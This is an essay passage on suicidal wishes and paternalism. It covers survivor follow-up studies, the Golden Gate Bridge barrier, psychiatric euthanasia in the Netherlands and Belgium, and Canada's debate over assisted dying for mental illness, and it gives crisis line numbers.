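Some wishes to die are not about the person's own suffering. People may believe, often falsely, that they are a burden and that their families would be better off without them. They are giving up their own good for others, and could want relief from suffering as much as anyone. Others think they deserve to die. If they would refuse relief because they think they don't deserve it, they are exceptions for the same reason as the guilty driver who wants to be punished. A third kind of person feels nothing, expects to feel nothing, and would rather be dead. This person is not trying to escape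 a painful feeling, and may not want happiness either. But it is fair to ask whether they would still choose death if they could care about things again. Tolstoy, who at his lowest wanted to escape from life, wrote that he still hoped for something from it.

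## How lasting the wish to die is, and what the law allows

If depression distorts people's view of the future, as Brandt thought, many wishes to die should fade when the depression lifts. How often they fade is an empirical question, and the answer affects what others may do about such a wish. Many countries let police or doctors temporarily stop a suicidal person. A few also let doctors end the life of someone whose mental suffering has gone on for years.

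Anyone who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, call 116 123 in Britain and Ireland, or call 113 in the Netherlands. Elsewhere, the emergency services or a local crisis line can help.

### After a crisis

The best-known follow-up dates from 1978. According to Speaking of Suicide's *Where Are They Now?* (2013), the researcher Richard Seiden followed 515 people whom highway patrol officers had stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. After an average of 26 years, 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. The remaining 6%, about 31 people, include everyone who had died by suicide.

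That is still a high rate. At roughly the American average of 12 suicides a year per 100,000 people, 0.3% of a group would die by suicide in 26 years. The people on the bridge may therefore have faced up to twenty times the ordinary risk, but the great majority of them never took their own lives.

Officers could stop only the people they noticed in time. Someone who hesitates for an hour is easier to notice than someone who acts at once, and is probably less sure about dying, so Seiden's 515 may have been more ambivalent than the people who died there. Many were presumably treated afterwards, and nobody can separate the effect of treatment from the effect of being interrupted. The figure also doesn't show how many of the survivors were glad to be alive.

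Larger reviews are not limited to one bridge. In 2014 Robert Carroll and his colleagues combined 177 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves, some of whom had not meant to die. A 2022 review by Arnaud Demesmaeker and his colleagues covered only people who had survived a suicide attempt.

| Group | Time since the crisis | Died by suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the bridge (Seiden) | 26 years on average | At most 6% |
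| Hospital patients after self-harm (Carroll) | 1 year | 1.6% |
| Hospital patients after self-harm (Carroll) | 5 years | 3.9% |
| Survivors of an attempt (Demesmaeker) | 1 year | 2.8% |
| Survivors of an attempt (Demesmaeker) | 5 years | 5.6% |
| Survivors of an attempt (Demesmaeker) | 10 years | 7.4% |

More than nine in ten survivors, then, had not died by suicide ten years later. But these reviews leave out the many people who died at the first attempt. J. Michael Bostwick and his colleagues (2016) followed 1,490 residents of a Minnesota county from their first recorded attempt. Eighty-one died by suicide, 48 of them in that first attempt. We cannot know how many of the 48 would have changed their minds. Some probably differed from the survivors only in being unlucky, while others may have been more determined to die.

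Of the 33 people in Minnesota who survived the first attempt and later died by suicide, 27 did so within a year. The danger is therefore greatest soon after a crisis, and someone who gets through the first year is much safer. Gregg Henriques and his colleagues reported in 2005 that survivors who said they wished they had died were about 2.5 times as likely as other survivors to die by suicide later.

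### How the wish changes within a day

Evan Kleiman and his colleagues (2017) used phones to ask 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients about their suicidal thoughts several times a day. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings differed sharply from the same person's rating a few hours earlier, and nearly everyone had at least one such change.

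Daniel Coppersmith and his colleagues (2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days and collected 20,255 ratings. For part of the study, they asked for ratings every ten minutes for an hour, because questions several hours apart can miss a short crisis. Periods of intense suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. A person's desire to die helped predict their later desire for about 20 hours, but their intention to act on it helped predict their later intention for only two or three hours.

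If this is right, the intention will often pass if someone is stopped for an afternoon, but the desire may still be there the next morning. Ratings could also go up and down in someone whose wish to die keeps coming back for years. The people in these studies were well enough to answer questions on a phone many times a week, so the ratings may not describe people in the worst crises.

Care after a crisis also matters, and it need not involve force. Motto and Bostrom (2001), in *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention*, studied 843 patients who had been in hospital for depression or suicidal feelings and had then refused further treatment or dropped out of it. They sent a randomly chosen group short letters, at least four times a year for five years, that expressed concern and asked for nothing. This group had a lower suicide rate than the other patients in the first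 two years, but the difference then shrank and was gone after 14 years. Later trials of similar messages have had mixed results, but a letter costs little and leaves the person entirely free.

### The net at the Golden Gate Bridge

If most suicidal crises pass, a barrier at a place where people often go to die should save lives. A recent test is San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, which has had a continuous barrier along all 1.7 miles since 1 January 2024, according to the Golden Gate Bridge District's *January 2024 Update On the Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Deterrent System* (2024). Most of the barrier is a net, with fencing in some places.

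*Golden Gate Bridge's suicide net appears to be working* (KTVU) reported that about 30 people a year had died by suicide at the bridge over the previous twenty years. There were 14 deaths in 2023, while workers were finishing the net, and eight in 2024. Attempts, previously about 200 a year, also fell, so the net seems to discourage people from trying. A campaigner told The Spokesman-Review early in 2026 that nobody had died in the last seven months of 2025, though one person had died since the new year. Even at the 2024 rate, seven months without a death would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. In September 2026, *Golden Gate Bridge Suicide Net Inspires New Federal Barrier Bill* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that two US senators had proposed helping state and local governments build similar barriers.

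The count at the bridge cannot show how many of these people died elsewhere. California has about 4,000 suicides a year, so even if all 30 did, the change would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation. Evidence from many sites is more useful. Jane Pirkis and her colleagues (2013) combined nine studies of barriers and found that deaths at the protected sites fell by 86%. Deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%, but from a lower level, and deaths of this kind across the cities fell by 28%. Toronto at first looked like an exception, with about 56 such deaths a year both before and after the city put a barrier on its most notorious bridge, but a longer follow-up found a fall there too.

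So some people go elsewhere, but most apparently do not. A barrier also restrains people very little, since someone with a settled wish to die can go home and still have that wish. Mill would seize a traveller only long enough to warn him, but even he could hardly call a barrier tyranny.

### Requests that last for years

A wish to die can also last. Some people with severe mental illness spend years asking for help to die while going through many treatments. Dutch law treats their requests the same way as requests from people with cancer. Since 2002, a doctor there may end a patient's life, or help the patient do so, if six conditions are met.

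1. The doctor is satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered.
2. The doctor is satisfied that the suffering is unbearable, with no prospect of improvement.
3. The doctor has told the patient about their condition and outlook.
4. The doctor and the patient have concluded together that there is no reasonable alternative.
5. At least one independent doctor has seen the patient and given a written opinion.
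6. The doctor ends the patient's life, or helps the patient to do so, with proper medical care.

The patient's own experience mainly determines whether suffering is unbearable, but the doctor must be able to understand why this patient cannot bear it. Whether the suffering could lessen is a medical judgement. In psychiatric cases, the doctor must also consult an independent psychiatrist. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees examine every case after the patient's death.

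According to den Exter (2025), in *Euthanasia Review Report*, lawmakers at first had physical illness in mind, and the practice gradually widened. But the Dutch Supreme Court had accepted that mental suffering could qualify in 1994, before the law existed. The case concerned Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who had helped a grieving woman to die. The court convicted him because no other doctor had examined her, but it did not punish him.

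| Year | Psychiatric euthanasia cases in the Netherlands |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 |
| 2015 | 56 |
| 2020 | 88 |
| 2023 | 138 |
| 2024 | 219 |
| 2025 | 174 |

In 2025 the Dutch review committees (RTE) received 10,341 reports of euthanasia, and the 174 psychiatric cases were about 1.7% of them. Nineteen of the psychiatric patients were under 30, down from 30 the year before. In Belgium, which has a similar law, the Federal Commission for the Control and Evaluation of Euthanasia registered 4,486 cases in 2025. Psychiatric conditions accounted for 1.6%, or about 72 people, up from 1.4% in 2024. CANS's *Aantal suïcides in Nederland in 2025* reports 1,785 suicides in the Netherlands that year, about ten times the number of Dutch psychiatric euthanasia cases.

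Critics think the practice has got out of hand. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) calls it "an organized clinical pathway" and points to the growing number of requests from young adults and, more recently, minors. The Dutch figures for 2025 fell by a fifth, but one year's fall does not show that the long rise has ended. The reasons for the rise are unclear. The review committees suspect that people now expect more say over their own deaths. Professionals interviewed for *Het RISE-onderzoek*, a Dutch study of the growth in euthanasia generally, also mentioned changing attitudes to death and changes in care.

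Counts of deaths leave out most of the people who ask for euthanasia. Kirsten Evenblij and her colleagues (2019) estimated from a survey of Dutch psychiatrists that between 1,100 and 1,150 psychiatric patients explicitly requested euthanasia in one year, and that 60 to 70 received it. Lizanne Schweren and her colleagues (2025) examined 397 applications from people under 24 to a specialist centre, now called Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, between 2012 and 2021. The centre takes on many patients whose own doctors will not help them.

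| Outcome of the application | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant withdrew it | 188 | 47% |
| The centre refused it | 178 | 45% |
| The applicant died by suicide while it was pending | 17 | 4% |
| The applicant died with a doctor's help | 12 | 3% |

Nearly half of these young people withdrew, which suggests that many of them did not have a settled wish to die. But an applicant who still wants to die may withdraw because they expect a refusal or tire of the procedure. The 17 suicides show that some wishes were serious, but the right treatment might have prevented those deaths.

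The psychiatrist Lieve Thienpont and her colleagues (2015) described 100 Belgian patients who had asked for euthanasia because of mental suffering. Doctors approved 48 requests and carried out 35. Eight people with approval postponed or cancelled because knowing they had the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. At the end of 2012, 57 of the 100 patients were alive, and 48 of those had put their requests on hold and were managing with regular, occasional or no therapy. Of the 43 who had died, six had died by suicide.

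Thienpont had assessed these patients herself, so she was not a neutral observer, and the follow-up lasted only a few years. Still, the eight cancellations suggest that people don't always simply want to die or not. Some of these patients may have wanted the option of dying more than death itself. But 35 others went through with euthanasia after a process that gave them many chances to stop.

Scott Kim and his colleagues (2016) studied the review committees' summaries of 66 Dutch cases of euthanasia or assisted suicide for psychiatric disorders from 2011 to 2014. Most patients had been ill for a long time, and many had been in hospital repeatedly or had attempted suicide. More than half had refused at least one treatment, sometimes because they had no motivation or feared side effects. In about a quarter of the cases, the doctors disagreed. Loneliness or isolation was mentioned in 56% of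 the summaries. A wish to die can persist for years and still depend on circumstances that somebody could change.

### Canada's postponed decision

Canada has three times set a date for allowing assisted death for mental illness alone. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026) sets out the history. After a Quebec court ruling in 2019, Parliament extended medical assistance in dying (MAID) to people who are not expected to die soon. The government wanted to keep excluding people whose only condition was a mental illness, and Parliament agreed, but added a clause to end the exclusion on 17 March 2023. Parliament then postponed the change by a year, and in 2024 by three more, until March 2027.

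In June 2026 a joint committee of Canadian MPs and senators recommended indefinitely excluding people whose only condition is a mental illness from medical assistance in dying (MAID). The government accepted the recommendation in October and introduced Bill C-41, which would remove the expiry date from the current exclusion. Anyone seeking MAID must have a "grievous and irremediable" condition, and Aiello (2026), in *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*, explains that this is very hard to establish for a mental illness. The bill would also stop a person with both a physical and a mental illness from using the mental illness to meet that requirement.

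MPs then voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to the House of Commons justice committee, according to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026). The vote is a poor measure of opinion on MAID for mental illness, because the same bill would let people with conditions such as Alzheimer's request MAID in advance. An MP who had chaired a committee on MAID joined Conservatives in wanting separate votes on the two questions. If Parliament does not pass the bill before 17 March 2027, the exclusion will end on that date.

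Most of the experts who appeared before the joint committee opposed the expansion. In their *Dissenting Report*, three senators who took part (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026) called the process "highly irregular and flawed" and the evidence poor, and asked the government to refer the question to the Supreme Court. The number of witnesses on each side is weak evidence if the committee's choice of witnesses is in dispute.

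### Arguments for and against

Some objections to psychiatric euthanasia concern the capacity to decide. A depressed person may want to die because of the depression, and then the choice is hardly voluntary in Feinberg's sense. But having a mental illness does not show that someone cannot decide. The Canadian Psychiatric Association (2026), which takes no position on whether mental illness alone should qualify, warns against discriminatory assumptions about decision-making capacity. It also notes that people with mental disorders can already request MAID if they have another eligible illness. A woman with both schizophrenia and cancer may therefore qualify, and her doctors have to judge whether she can decide, which they could also do if she had no cancer.

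The usual tests of capacity may not detect the effects of depression. They check mainly whether a patient understands the facts, can reason about them and can see how they apply to her own case. Thomas Hindmarch and his colleagues, who reviewed the research in 2013, thought that the last of these abilities was the most likely to suffer in depression. A patient can correctly report that one in four people like her recover, yet be unable to imagine being one of them. An assessor has to look for this failure, and is more likely to find it by meeting the patient repeatedly over a long period than in a single interview.

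The argument from prognosis does not depend on capacity. In a large American trial from 2006, known as STAR*D, depressed patients who did not recover with one treatment could move on to another, up to four times. The symptoms largely disappeared in 37% of patients at the first step, 31% at the second, 14% at the third and 13% at the fourth. Someone who had failed two treatments and tried two more would have a chance of

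1 − (0.86 × 0.87) = 0.25,

assuming that everyone stayed in treatment. A 2023 reanalysis by Ed Pigott and his colleagues found that the trial had overstated its success, so the real chance is probably lower. These figures describe a group, and a doctor has to judge one person. After reviewing the research, Marie Nicolini and her colleagues concluded that doctors cannot accurately predict whether a particular patient with treatment-resistant depression will recover in the long run.

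Supporters of access reply that doctors can't always predict the course of chronic physical pain either, yet the law lets those patients decide how much more uncertainty they will accept. The political scientist Emmett Macfarlane (2026), in *The federal government's proposed ban on MAID for mental health*, calls the Canadian exclusion disability discrimination. The comparison with pain is strong, but opponents can answer that the uncertainty is greater in psychiatry and that wanting to die is often a symptom of the illness itself, which is rarely true of arthritis. Both points are fair, but these are differences of degree and frequency, and they support stricter checks on psychiatric requests more clearly than refusing every one.

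The strongest remaining worry is about pressure on people who are poor, lonely or badly treated. Someone may ask to die because she has no decent housing or has waited two years for therapy, and a doctor who agrees may be treating a failure of public services as an illness. Kim's figures on isolation make this hard to dismiss. But refusing her request does not get her a home or a therapist, and she may go on suffering without them. The worry is a good reason to require that she has actually been offered help, and to be suspicious of a government that pays for assisted deaths more readily than for treatment.

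If doctors wrongly refuse a request to die, they can change their decision later, but if they wrongly agree, nobody can undo the death. This is a reason to wait when the chance of recovery is good or unknown. It weakens with each year that passes, because a person in agony who is wrongly refused suffers every day.

### What a temporary stop can establish

The officers at the Golden Gate Bridge did almost exactly what Mill's passer-by does. They had no time to find out whether the person in front of them was delirious, misinformed, drunk, grieving or clear-headed. Soft paternalism allows them to hold the person until somebody can find out. The follow-up studies give them a further reason to do so, since most people they stop will not go on to die by suicide.

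How long a stop may last depends on what it is meant to find out. A few hours are usually enough for an intense intention to weaken or for someone to sober up. California law lets officials hold a person who is a danger to themselves for up to 72 hours for assessment, and keeping them longer requires a new decision. Finding out whether a wish comes from a passing depression takes much longer. Jan Spijker and his colleagues found in 2002 that half of the depressive episodes in a Dutch population sample ended within three months, while about a fifth lasted more than two years. Canada's 90-day minimum for assessing people who are not near death would be longer than only about half of such episodes, so a psychiatric request would need a much longer minimum. Nobody could justify locking a person up for that long, but a doctor can decline to act on a request while continuing to treat the patient.

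A temporary stop becomes permanent control when nothing the person does or says could end it. This can happen if an assessor treats the wish to die as proof of incapacity, because then everyone with that wish fails the test. Feinberg presumed that a man who wants to harm himself is not choosing voluntarily, but he let the man show otherwise. Canada's mental illness exclusion gives psychiatric patients no such opportunity. It began as a two-year pause while doctors worked out how to assess them, and Magennis and Carlson (2026), in *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*, object that it is now set to become indefinite.

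Defenders of the exclusion can say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell which patients will not recover. That is a respectable reason to wait if people are still looking for one, and the exclusion's expiry date at least obliged Parliament to revisit the question. Defenders can also say that the law does not physically stop anyone from attempting suicide, which has not been a crime in Canada since 1972, and that a right not to be stopped is not a right to a doctor's help. Even in the Netherlands, a doctor may refuse any request for euthanasia, however well founded.

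This is true, but a ban also stops a willing doctor. On Feinberg's view, if a competent adult asks for help and another agrees to give it, the test is whether the request is voluntary enough, so the ban needs a justification beyond the patient's own good. Protecting *other* patients, whose requests doctors might wrongly approve, could be such a justification, and Mill might have accepted it as preventing harm to others.

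Suppose that Ilse, who is 58, has been severely depressed for 24 years. She has had every treatment her doctors think has a reasonable chance of working, and she still sees a therapist. She has a home and a devoted brother. She has asked to die for nine years, in good weeks as well as bad. Two psychiatrists who have known her for years can find no confusion, pressure or false belief behind her request, and they share her doubt that she will recover. A police officer was right to stop her on a bridge when she was 34, but would now have little left to find out about what she wants. People who would still refuse her request may be right that she could recover at 60, or that a rule allowing her to die would let others die by mistake, but they can no longer say they are only making sure of what she wants.
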